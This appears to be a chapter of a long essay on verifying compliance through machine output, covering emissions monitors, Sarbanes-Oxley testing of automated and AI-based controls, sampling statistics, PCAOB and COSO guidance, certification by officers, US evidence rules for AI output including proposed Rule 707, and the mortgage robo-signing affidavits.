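Schakenbach and colleagues, who helped run the programme, credit its compliance rate of more than 99% to eleven features, including automatic penalties and public data. They had no similar programme without those features to compare it with. Still, it is fairly clear why Congress and EPA could let monitor readings decide compliance. A ton of SO2 is a physical quantity, so two competent teams measuring the same stack should get nearly the same answer. The reference method provides the second measurement, and EPA can compare the percentage difference with a limit. Each monitor is tested on its own stack, whereas the English presumption covered computers in general. Because missing data cost money, owners cannot gain by switching a monitor off when emissions rise.

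A regulator could copy some of this for the nightly check on two-factor login. If the program failed to read an account, the regulator could count that account as unprotected, which would give the company a reason to fix the program's permissions. An assessor could try to log in to a sample of accounts with only a password and compare the results with the program's. But no instrument measures whether a substitute approved under New York's rule is secure enough. Two competent assessors might disagree, and neither opinion could serve as the reference value for testing the program.

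## From 2002: Sarbanes-Oxley and the testing of automated controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, so that investors could trust company accounts. Profit cannot be checked with a second instrument, as smokestack emissions can, because it depends partly on estimates, and two honest accountants can reach different figures. The Act therefore concentrates on the procedures that produce the accounts. Senior officers must vouch for those procedures, and at larger listed companies an outside auditor must test them. Many of the procedures are programs, so auditors had to decide how much testing a program needs.

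### What the officers sign and what the auditor attests

Section 302 covers every annual and quarterly report that a listed company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the U.S. Code (2010), the chief executive and the chief financial officer certify that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. They also certify that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. The rest of the certificate is about controls, the manual or automated procedures meant to prevent or detect errors. The officers accept responsibility for the controls, state that they have evaluated them, and confirm that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious deficiencies.

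Section 404 also requires management to assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective, and the auditor to attest to that assessment. Congress later exempted smaller companies from the attestation requirement. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the standards for these audits and inspects the firms that perform them.

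Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the current standard, a company fails if it has even one material weakness, meaning a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go undetected, whether or not one ever has. An auditor cannot infer that a control works because the accounts contain no errors, and must test the control itself. This is a stricter requirement than the appeals court in *Vela* applied to the phone company's computers.

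Section 906 requires a further certificate with each periodic report that contains financial statements. According to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the section's requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum is $5 million and 20 years. Both offences require knowledge, so an officer who unknowingly certifies a false report commits neither.

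### Testing a program once

Suppose a company pays a supplier only when the invoice matches both a purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, the 2004 standard that AS 2201 replaced, worked through two versions of this control.

In one version, a clerk does the matching. The auditor selects 25 payments and finds the clerk's initials on the paperwork. The initials do not show that the clerk looked carefully, or at all, so the auditor repeats all 25 matches.

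In the other version a program does the matching, and the auditor tries to get bad transactions past it:

- recording a delivery that has no purchase order
- submitting the same invoice twice
- submitting an invoice that differs from the order by more than the permitted 10 pieces or $1,000
- paying a supplier that is not on the approved list

The program rejects each attempt. The auditor also confirms that its exception report lists one unmatched item and leaves out one matched item. Each variation needs only one attempt, a "test of one", on the reasoning that a computer treats all similar cases the same way.

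A test in July shows only how the program behaved in July. Auditors extend the result to the rest of the year by testing the IT general controls, which govern who can access or change the software and its data. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor also compares the programs' compilation dates with the date the company installed them. Without such checks, an employee could raise the $1,000 tolerance to $100,000, approve a friend's inflated invoice, and restore the old setting before anyone looked. AS 2201 therefore treats an automated control as generally lower risk than a manual one, but only if the relevant IT general controls are effective.

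The same reasoning lets an auditor carry results from one year to the next, which the PCAOB calls benchmarking. The auditor tests the program once to set a baseline. In later years the auditor may skip that test after verifying that the program has not changed, provided that the general controls are still effective and the auditor keeps testing them. Benchmarking suits purchased software whose vendor does not let customers alter the code. Even then, a program that calculates interest depends on a table of rates, which someone can corrupt without touching the program. A change in the business can also make a control ineffective, as when the control was written for positive amounts and staff begin to enter credits as negative ones. The auditor must therefore set a new baseline from time to time.

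A test of one is good evidence that a program will handle the same case the same way again, but much weaker evidence about cases the auditor did not try. A till that loses a sale only under a rare combination of events would pass, because no auditor would think to test that combination. The method works best for a control like invoice matching, whose rule is short enough that the auditor can list the ways to break it.

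An auditor could test the nightly check on two-factor login by switching off two-factor login on a trial account and seeing whether the program reported it. The general controls would then include control over the list of accounts the program reads. SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a firm's data security, depend on such tests.

### Why an AI control needs more tests

Suppose the company replaces the matching program with a language model, which can read invoices in any layout and decide whether each one fits its order. The model has no written rule for the auditor to test, and it may treat two nearly identical invoices differently, so one correct answer is little evidence that the next will be correct. The auditor has to go back to checking a sample, as with the clerk.

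If a control gives the wrong result in a share *p* of cases, the probability that *n* randomly chosen cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves open at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a sample of 25 cases shows no failures, the control's true failure rate could still be as high as 11.3%, at 95% confidence. A control that failed on one invoice in nine would produce a clean sample of 25 about one time in twenty. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, reprinted from the accounting profession's sampling guide, gives the same figures.

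| Cases tested | Highest error rate if none is wrong | Highest error rate if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.7% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

For a sample of one, the formula gives 95%, so an auditor who tested the model once and got a correct answer could rule out only error rates above 95%.

Auditors already accept this much uncertainty about work done by people. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large accounting firms and found that their usual settings led to samples of 22 to 59 items per control. The firms sampled manual controls often and automated ones less often. It would be odd to reject a model for a 5% error rate while accepting a clerk on evidence that cannot rule out an 11% error rate. A model is also easier to test. A company can run it on 3,000 old invoices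 in an afternoon, and if it gets all of them right, the upper limit on its error rate falls to 0.1%. Most of the work is establishing the correct answer for each invoice.

The formula works only if the tested cases are a random sample of the ones that matter, and that condition is easier to violate with a model. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) describes a legal team whose AI tool found termination clauses accurately in clean PDFs but did much worse on scanned faxes. (COSO, a committee of five American accounting and auditing bodies, publishes the framework that companies most often use to assess their financial controls.) If faxes made up 4% of the contracts and the tool misread every fax but nothing else, a random sample of 25 contracts would contain no faxes 36% of the time, and the auditor would see a perfect score. Sampling faxes separately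 would reveal the errors, but an auditor would do that only if someone already suspected a problem with faxes.

Test results can also go out of date when the software changes. In the same case, a vendor's update to the text-recognition software reduced the tool's accuracy, and the team had to reverse it. Benchmarking suits software that the customer cannot change, but customers often cannot stop a vendor from changing a hosted AI model. If the vendor replaces the model in June, twenty-five clean results from March are not evidence about the new one. A company that can keep the model at one version, and record which version it is, is in a much better position to rely on earlier results.

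### Continuous auditing

An alternative to larger samples is to have software examine every transaction as it happens. Researchers were working on this well before Sarbanes-Oxley. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991) described a method developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories for auditing large systems that no longer left a paper trail. The software drew key figures from the system under audit, compared them with standards for how the system should behave, and alerted an auditor when they differed. The auditor then had to find out why. An unexpected fall in bills issued, for instance, might mean a lost file or a slow week for business.

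Alles and colleagues (2006) reported on a pilot in the internal IT audit department of Siemens in the United States. They built a separate monitoring program with read-only access to the settings in the company's business software. They started from the auditors' existing checklist and concluded that people greatly underestimate how much of an audit can be turned into formal rules. A program can easily compare a setting with its approved value, but many checklist items mixed a factual check with a judgment, so the researchers had to separate the two and leave the judgment to people.

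They also had to deal with large numbers of false alarms. A program that examines everything will flag many harmless exceptions, and a person has to look at each one or decide to ignore it. If a program checks 100,000 payments a month and wrongly flags 1% of them, that creates 1,000 investigations. A tired reviewer may start approving them unread, which would make the approvals as doubtful as the initials the auditor found on the clerk's invoices.

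### The rules on electronic evidence since 2024

In June 2024, the PCAOB amended two standards to address outside auditors' use of such tools: AS 1105, on audit evidence, and AS 2301, on how auditors respond to risk. The changes apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), some auditors already ran software over every transaction in an account, but the old standards did not specify what they had to do about flagged items. The amendments specify how auditors should investigate those items. They also require an auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes to achieve each of them. The board expressly left out matters specific to artificial intelligence.

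The most disputed change concerns electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor, such as a bank's file of customer payments. The new paragraph .10A requires the auditor to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then to test either whether the company modified it or the controls over receiving and keeping it. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents audit firms, had objected that the draft seemed to require auditors who chose to test controls to always test IT general controls. It wanted auditors to decide how much testing was necessary.

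The firms got much of what they wanted in September 2025. In its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), the PCAOB undertook not to treat a missing test as a violation if the auditor concludes that there is no more than a remote possibility that someone modified the information in a way that made it unreliable. This is reasonable for a low-risk file that the auditor can compare with other evidence. But the auditor who judges whether the risk is remote also saves money by skipping the test, so that judgment deserves particular attention when managers have a reason to alter the file.

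American auditors still apply general standards to AI. CalCPA, the California society of accountants, reported in 2026 that firms use generative AI mostly for research and drafting and assume that existing standards allow it, though the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this. Inspectors have criticised firms that used AI to find suspicious accounting entries without recording how they had calibrated the tool or dealt with false alarms, a failing even if the tool's results were right. But a PCAOB board member has warned that excessive demands for documentation could make AI costlier to defend than manual sampling.

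The PCAOB began studying data and technology in audits in 2017. In 2026, under a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, it asked for public comment on its plans to 2030, including how to update its standards for AI. It is also setting up a process for auditors to raise new questions about AI. The changes to AS 2201 that take effect on December 15, 2026 amend one planning paragraph and add another paragraph at the end, so the rules on benchmarking do not change.

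Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance in June 2025 on using and documenting AI in audits. Its accompanying review found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality.

COSO released its guidance for companies on February 23, 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance, which is not binding, advises companies to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence. If management relies on that output to show that a financial control works, the company should keep the prompt, the settings and the model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and retain enough evidence to support the control. COSO also suggests that companies may have to redefine a "control failure", because a model will sometimes be wrong. They would set tolerable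 error levels in advance instead of expecting a simple pass or fail result.

COSO defines non-reliance too generously in one case. If an employee repeats the model's matching "on all or a sample of items", COSO counts that as non-reliance and accepts less evidence. But an employee who checks 25 of 10,000 matches leaves the company relying on the model for the other 9,975.

### Whether an officer can certify what nobody can reconstruct

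In a 2026 paper, Li argues that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) undermine the certificates. Sarbanes-Oxley is based on the assumption that people design and operate the controls, and that an auditor can find out who operated each one and reconstruct the evidence afterwards. If an agent makes accounting decisions through a process that nobody can see or repeat, the chief executive is vouching for something they cannot evaluate. Li calls this "epistemic opacity in the certification chain".

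Sampath (2026), in *When AI Writes the Number, Who Has a Reasonable Basis to Certify*, makes a similar argument from consulting work at large companies. When people prepared the figures, an officer could trace them back through a chain of employees, each of whom could explain a decision. A model leaves a gap in that chain, and lawyers cannot question the model under oath. In one example, a company's system automatically approved payments that met every set threshold but were based on wrong data, so the company overpaid some suppliers and underpaid others.

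The example supports a different conclusion from the one Sampath draws. A threshold is about as transparent as a control can be, so anyone could have reconstructed why the system approved each payment. The company went wrong because nobody had tested the data going into the system, which is a familiar failure with ordinary software.

A strong reply to the general argument is that officers have always certified work they could not inspect. The finance chief of a company with 50,000 employees has never met most of the people who enter its transactions and cannot read the source code of its accounting software. Section 302 accommodates this by basing the certification on what the officer knows, and the controls need to provide only reasonable assurance. The PCAOB acknowledges in AS 2201 that controls are subject to "lapses in judgment and breakdowns resulting from human failures".

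Auditors also haven't depended much on people's explanations of their own decisions. AS 2201 ranks asking questions as the weakest kind of test, insufficient on its own, and repeating the control as the strongest. A clerk who approved an invoice eight months ago may not remember why, and may invent a plausible reason, so the auditor checks whether the invoice matches the order. The same check works for an agent's approval, even when the process behind it is obscure.

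The reply is convincing for tasks with a checkable answer, which probably include most of the high-volume work that companies want to automate. It is weaker as a comparison with employees, who contribute more than correct answers. A clerk told to backdate an invoice may refuse or report it, and knows that complying could lead to dismissal or prosecution. A company cannot assume that an agent will object, and punishing the agent would deter nobody. Under AS 2201, the auditor should also consider whether "the person performing the control" has the authority and competence to do it. Test results can serve as evidence of competence, but authority has to come from someone at the company. Liability for the agent's errors is a separate legal question.

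The other weakness concerns estimates. When a bank sets aside money for loans that may go bad, nobody can know the right figure until years later, so the auditor has to examine the assumptions behind it. If an agent produces only the figure, there are no assumptions to examine. Asking it for an explanation may not help, because a model can write a persuasive account that does not describe how it reached the number. Li's objection is strong here, and a larger sample would not answer it.

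Companies can avoid much of the problem by asking the agent for inputs and a calculation instead of a figure. The agent can propose a default rate for each type of loan, cite the records behind each rate, and put the calculation in a spreadsheet. A credit officer can then challenge the rates, and an auditor can recompute the total. How the agent chose the rates remains hidden, but the bank no longer relies on that process, because the certifying officers can defend the estimate from the records and the arithmetic.

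## From 2007: machine output in American courts and the attempt at an AI evidence rule

A lawyer can cross-examine the credit officer who signs off an estimate, but not the AI agent that proposed the default rates behind it. The hearsay rule covers only statements by people, so it does not keep the agent's output out of court. Since 2023 the federal judiciary has been trying to write a rule that would make a program's conclusion at least as hard to admit as an engineer's.

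### Whose statement a printout is

In *United States v. Washington* (2007), prosecutors charged a man with driving under the influence on a federal parkway in Maryland. Three technicians had tested his blood with a gas chromatograph and other instruments, which printed about twenty pages of data. The technicians did not testify. Instead, the laboratory's director told the court that the data showed alcohol and the drug PCP in the blood. The defendant objected that the evidence really came from the technicians. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit disagreed, two to one. The majority reasoned that the technicians had no knowledge of their own about what was in the blood, so the data came from the instruments, and an instrument cannot make a statement. It treated doubts about a faulty instrument as a matter for authentication. The dissenting judge replied that the instruments could not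 have produced the data without the technicians' work, so the defendant should have been able to question them.

The Ninth Circuit extended the idea to mapping software in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Border agents had arrested a man for re-entering the country illegally, and he said he was still in Mexico when they arrested him. Prosecutors offered a Google Earth image in which a digital tack, labelled with the GPS coordinates an agent had noted for the arrest, appeared north of the border. The court said the tack would have been classic hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it by hand, but that when someone types in coordinates and the program places the tack, no person has asserted anything about the location. The judges took judicial notice that Google Earth had placed this tack automatically, and upheld the use of the image.

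The distinction works well for a tack, whose position anyone can check against a map, but it produces an odd result for longer chains of reasoning. The hearsay rule covers less of a report as a program does more of the work, and a report that an AI agent writes from start to finish may escape the rule entirely.

### The certificate attached to the result

Different rules apply when a person vouches for the machine in a criminal case. The Sixth Amendment gives the accused the right to confront opposing witnesses, and since 2004 the Supreme Court has applied it to "testimonial" statements, roughly those made with a prosecution in view. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn certificates from a state laboratory to prove that a substance was cocaine. The Court held, 5–4, that the analysts had to appear in court. Its concern about relying on certificates alone proved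 justified in 2012, when police arrested Annie Dookhan, a chemist at that laboratory who had reported results for samples she never tested. Prosecutors eventually dropped more than 21,000 drug cases.

*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) dealt more directly with machine output. A gas chromatograph had measured a driver's blood alcohol, and the analyst who signed the certificate was on unpaid leave by the time of the trial, so the state sent a colleague. New Mexico's highest court accepted this because the analyst had merely copied a number from the instrument. The Supreme Court disagreed because he had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken and that he had followed the correct procedure, and his colleague could not answer questions about either. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result, noted that the state had not tried to offer the printout by itself. The Court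 therefore did not overturn *Washington*.

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the state again sent a substitute, who gave an independent opinion based on an absent analyst's notes. The Court held that when notes support an opinion only if they are true, the jury is hearing them for their truth. Judge Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, writes that lower courts now disagree about whether an expert may rely on an absent analyst's report without showing it to the jury, though most have said no. The laboratory director in *Washington* could probably still testify because he relied on instrument data, but someone has to connect that data to the defendant's blood, and the label on a test tube is a person's statement.

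A compliance attestation often mixes machine records with testimonial statements. Suppose prosecutors charge an executive with knowingly certifying a false report about two-factor login. They offer the nightly settings logs and a memo, signed for the trial, in which an administrator states, "I ran the check against every account and excluded none." The logs are machine records, so the hearsay rule does not keep them out. The memo is testimonial, so the administrator must come to court. This requirement makes sense because such a check most easily goes wrong in the choice of accounts.

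If an AI agent writes the same sentence about its own work, the reasoning in *Washington* suggests that no person has made a statement, so nobody has to appear. The executive would lose the chance to question someone about the accounts. A judge could avoid this by attributing the sentence to whoever set the agent's task, but the *Washington* majority declined to attribute the instruments' data to the technicians who ran them. The Confrontation Clause does not apply in civil cases, where the parties have only the ordinary hearsay rule.

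### What a certificate can replace

Two rules added in 2017 let a party establish authenticity with a certificate instead of a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generated, such as the settings log. Rule 902(14) covers copies. For example, a technician can certify that the hash of a copied hard drive matches the hash of the original. Under either rule, the party must give the opponent advance notice and a chance to inspect the material. These certificates can usually withstand a challenge under *Melendez-Diaz*, because the Court there accepted that a clerk may certify a copy of an existing record. A certificate that also interpreted the record for the jury would be much more like the analysts' certificates in that case.

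A certificate under Rule 902(13) can establish that a program's output is authentic without settling whether it is reliable. The rule refers to a process that "produces an accurate result", but its drafters wrote in the official note that a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". The two questions differ partly in their standard of proof, which is lower for authenticity than for an expert's method under Rule 702. A judge who doubts that a program works may therefore have to accept the certificate, but ought to reject the same analysis if an expert presented it.

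In practice, judges often conflate the two, as *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026), an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, shows. It examines federal opinions from January 2020 to April 1, 2026 that discuss Rule 901(b)(9), which lets a party authenticate an item by showing that the process that produced it is accurate. There were only 19 such opinions (12 civil and seven criminal). The evidence was admissible, or potentially admissible, in 12 cases. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two. Otherwise, the judge or the opponent usually raised it. Thirteen opinions also mentioned the simpler method of calling a witness who knows what the item is.

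A Mississippi court found a certificate for a UPS truck's tracking data inadequate because it did not address the system's accuracy. In another case, an appeals court accepted a witness's account of tracking missing mail with an Apple AirTag, although she did not know how the device worked internally. In a 2021 case brought by a New York grocery, the court suggested that the government would need an expert to authenticate an algorithm's output, but not the underlying data. The same distinction applies to a compliance attestation, where the settings log is the underlying data and the word "compliant" is the algorithm's output.

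The study covers only written opinions that cite the rule by number, so it cannot show how often machine output reaches a jury unchallenged. Only one of the 19 cases involved AI, which had reportedly decrypted and organised a set of messages.

### Experts who rely on AI

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert uses a machine's output to form an opinion. State courts have comparable rules, which can expose how little an expert understands the tool, as happened in *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute. A beneficiary complained that the trustee had kept a property in the Bahamas when she should have sold it. The beneficiary's expert estimated what the sale proceeds would have earned elsewhere, and used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check the arithmetic. On the stand he could not recall what he had typed, or say what sources Copilot had used or how it worked.

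The judge then had court staff ask Copilot on three computers what $250,000 in a particular Vanguard fund would have become between the end of 2004 and January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. The question has one correct answer, and nobody in the room could say which figure, if any, was right, though a difference of about 0.3% would hardly matter in a rough estimate of damages. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence in advance and that the court should hold a hearing on its reliability before admitting it. *Weber* is a trial-level decision and does not bind other courts.

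Experts have kept making the mistake. In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported on a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert had used ChatGPT to help create his report. In both cases, the other side could question a witness, but it is much less clear that Rule 702 applies if a party offers the output directly, or through an employee who, in Furman's words, merely "pressed the button".

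### The proposed Rule 707

Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for treating machines as a distinct kind of source in *Machine Testimony* (2017). When a jury relies on a program's conclusion, she argued, it relies on the program's credibility much as it would on a witness's. The program can be wrong because of how people designed it, what they fed into it or how they ran it, and the output alone may not reveal this. Since an oath or cross-examination would be pointless, Roth proposed substitutes, including access to the software before trial so that the opponent can test it.

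In a 2016 New York murder prosecution, one DNA program, STRmix, linked the defendant to a sample from the victim's fingernail, while a rival program, TrueAllele, gave an inconclusive result. The judge excluded the STRmix evidence because the state's laboratory had not validated the program for its own use.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Furman chairs and which drafts amendments to the federal rules, took up AI in October 2023. In August 2025 it published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if the same conclusion would have had to meet them coming from a witness. The rule exempted "simple scientific instruments". As an example of evidence the rule might cover, Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* describes an accounting analysis by an AI trained on millions of financial records,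 offered by the defence in a fraud trial.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments, according to the papers for its May meeting (2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony, as its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains. The New York City Bar Association and the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

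The Department of Justice opposed the rule. It argued in a letter, described in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, that existing rules already apply to AI evidence and that the new one "is likely to create problems where few problems currently exist". The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, feared that the text would encourage unreliable evidence (*WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI*, February). This worry is reasonable, since a rule that explains how to admit AI output without an expert may tempt parties not to call one.

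The redundancy argument is partly right, because a careful judge can already refuse to let a party evade Rule 702. But the judge has to extend a rule written for witnesses, and another judge may not do so. Most commentators agreed on a different criticism, that the term "machine-generated" was far too broad. Read literally, it covered emails, phone records and much else that courts routinely admit without trouble.

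On May 7, 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It redrafted the text instead, with three main changes:

- The rule now covers "a product of artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.
- The party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, although a court may accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances".
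- The party must give the opponent reasonable notice.

The notice requirement may be the most valuable of these. An opponent who does not know that an AI wrote a report has no reason to object to it, and without an objection the judge may never consider its reliability. The definition is harder to apply. A program that looks up one setting and returns "compliant" follows a fixed rule and uses no machine learning, yet it could arguably count as a system that makes decisions, so companies would have to litigate whether their ordinary checking software was AI.

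### Whether test results can replace the expert

Commentators disagreed most sharply over whether an expert should always be required. One group wanted an expert in every case. Others replied that unbiased validation tests, which measure how often a system is right, could establish reliability without one. A few thought AI might eventually become "self-validating", which would make a strict requirement outdated.

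In its draft note, the committee tries to accommodate both sides. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not proved reliability. The party may overcome this by having an expert show how developers trained the system and how seldom it errs. "Convincing validation tests and objective studies" with a low error rate might therefore suffice, but only as an exception. The committee also directs judges to ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether its tests resembled the case at hand, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output.

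A measured error rate is better evidence of a model's reliability than an explanation of how the model works. An engineer may describe the design in detail without knowing whether the model misreads one approval in ten or one in a thousand. But someone still has to say whether the tested cases resemble the disputed one, because a study's results can't establish that for a case it didn't include.

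A jury could also receive an AI's conclusion without hearing how often the AI is wrong. A judge deciding whether to admit evidence may read a validation study even if the study is inadmissible, but the jury usually may not, unless a witness presents it or a hearsay exception applies. In its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents defence lawyers and companies, asked the committee to consider this problem. The draft note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it, which would help a little.

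Self-validation is much less promising. A tool that misreads scanned faxes will probably misread them again when it checks its own output. To find the error, it would need correct answers from another source, and the check would then be ordinary validation, no matter who or what ran it.

### After the October meeting

The committee scheduled a conference with technical experts and practising lawyers for October 15, 2026, to help it decide whether a rule was needed. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project by early November, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. Even if the committee revives Rule 707, the redraft needs another round of public comment, and the *Texas Law Review* essay puts the earliest possible effective date at December 2029.

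A companion draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), is also on hold. It would require a party who claims that an item is an AI fabrication to produce some evidence of that. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee saw little urgency, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced such a challenge. The draft would matter for a forged screenshot of a settings page, but not for a genuine report with a wrong conclusion.

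Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School has instead proposed expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, so that courts would admit them only under one of the existing exceptions. Under the current rules, nothing directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of Bellin's forthcoming article on the proposal.

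The committee had doubted that hearsay law fits, because the cure for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI. That objection is not decisive, since courts already use the hearsay exceptions to decide which statements to admit from dead witnesses, who can't be cross-examined either. A bigger worry is that the exception for business records relies on routine, and a program that runs routinely can make the same mistake every night. Bellin's approach would deal well with the officer who quotes a chatbot, but for compliance reports much would depend on how seriously judges took the proviso about untrustworthy methods.

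Ontario may get a rule first. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted provisions on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and the text is expected in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

### One AI-written report under the present rules

Suppose thieves break into a company's customer files in March, and a customer sues in federal court. Each month an AI agent reads the company's settings logs and its written approvals for substitutes for two-factor login, then writes a report. The March report concludes that two-factor login or an approved substitute protected every account, and that the company therefore complied with New York's regulation. The company wants the jury to see the report.

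It could offer the report alone, with an administrator's certificate under Rule 902(13). The certificate should describe how the agent works and why its results are accurate, or a judge might reject it as the Mississippi court rejected the one for the UPS truck. Under *Washington* and *Lizarraga-Tirado*, the report is probably not hearsay. If the customer objects that the agent is unreliable, the judge may demand the showing that Rule 702 requires of an expert, exclude the report as misleading, or let the jury decide how much weight to give it. No federal rule specifies which of these the judge should do. If the customer does not object, the judge will very likely admit the report.

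Calling the administrator to testify helps slightly, because the customer's lawyer can ask which logs the agent received and whether anyone left accounts out. But a non-expert witness cannot give opinions that depend on specialised knowledge, so the administrator can confirm where the report came from but can say very little about whether its reasoning is sound.

The safest choice is an engineer who qualifies as an expert and has done some work of her own. She could compare the logs with the report, test the agent on accounts whose status she knows, and explain why the approved substitutes were secure. If she only repeats the agent's conclusion, she is in the position of the expert in *Weber*, and she will at least need the agent's instructions, its version and the files it read. Even then, she can probably testify only to the first half of the conclusion, because federal judges generally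 do not let experts tell a jury that someone complied with the law.

The company might also call the report a business record, since the agent writes one every month. This would help if the judge regarded the report as hearsay after all, perhaps because employees had edited it. The business records exception expressly covers opinions, but some judges still want an expert behind an opinion that needs expertise. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), however, the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway engineer's account of a crossing accident as a record made in the regular course of business, because its main use was in litigation. A report the company ordered after the customer sued would meet the same objection.

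All of this changes if the agent reported that twelve accounts were unprotected, because the customer would then offer the report and the company would attack the agent's reliability. That argument would be awkward if the company's executives had relied on the same agent's reports when they signed the annual certification.

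## 2009 to 2026: robo-signing, Volkswagen and the Post Office

In the 2000s, employees of American mortgage servicers, which collect loan payments and foreclose when borrowers stop paying, swore to thousands of statements they had not properly read, so the certification failed even though the loan records were mostly right. Executives who sign a certification without checking the reports behind it would be repeating this failure. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed an accurate laboratory test, but regulators wrongly concluded from it that the cars were clean on the road. At the British Post Office, the record itself was wrong, and courts convicted hundreds of people based on it.

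### Affidavits that nobody had checked

In about half of American states, a lender needs a court order to foreclose. A judge can grant one without a trial if the servicer files an affidavit (a sworn written statement) stating what the borrower owes. The employee who signs it must have personal knowledge of the facts, which in practice means having looked them up in the servicer's records. Servicers and their law firms produced these affidavits in bulk from computer files, so the signer was often the last person who might have noticed a mistake.

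Jeffrey Stephan, who signed documents for GMAC Mortgage, testified in December 2009 that he signed about 10,000 a month. That is roughly one a minute if he did nothing else all day. In June 2010, he was questioned by Thomas Cox, a volunteer lawyer for the Maine homeowner Nicolle Bradbury. Stephan said that he looked at the figures, but did not read every paragraph, check that the exhibits were attached, or sign in front of the notary who certified that he had. Beth Cottrell of JPMorgan Chase testified in another case that her team of eight signed about 18,000 documents a month.

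The monthly totals of signed affidavits were powerful evidence because nobody can verify a loan history in a minute, so there was no need to reopen individual files. A lawyer could likewise ask an officer who approves an AI agent's compliance reports how many they approve each month.

The judge in Bradbury's case had already ruled largely in favour of Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that owned her loan. After reading Stephan's testimony, he withdrew that ruling, found that Fannie Mae had submitted the affidavit in bad faith, and ordered it to pay some of her legal costs. Maine's highest court upheld the decision in 2011 and called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice", but held no one in contempt. Other courts often let servicers file a corrected affidavit and continue. From October 2010, New York's courts also required the lender's lawyer to confirm in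 writing that a named bank employee had checked the papers. This gave the court a second signer who could lose a professional licence, but the lawyer still had to rely on what the employee said.

Federal bank examiners reviewed about 2,800 foreclosure files and reported in April 2011 that the borrowers were seriously delinquent. But they also found some foreclosures that the servicer should have stopped, for instance because the borrower had military protection, had just filed for bankruptcy, or was keeping up payments under a trial agreement. Someone who checked only the figures, as Stephan did, would have missed all of these.

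DocX, a document-processing company in Georgia, went further and forged signatures. Its employees signed one another's names on mortgage papers, and many used the name of a colleague, Linda Green, because it was short and easy to spell. Prosecutors said DocX produced more than a million fraudulently signed and notarised documents between 2003 and 2009. Lorraine Brown, who had run the company, pleaded guilty in November 2012 to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud, and a federal judge sentenced her to five years in prison.

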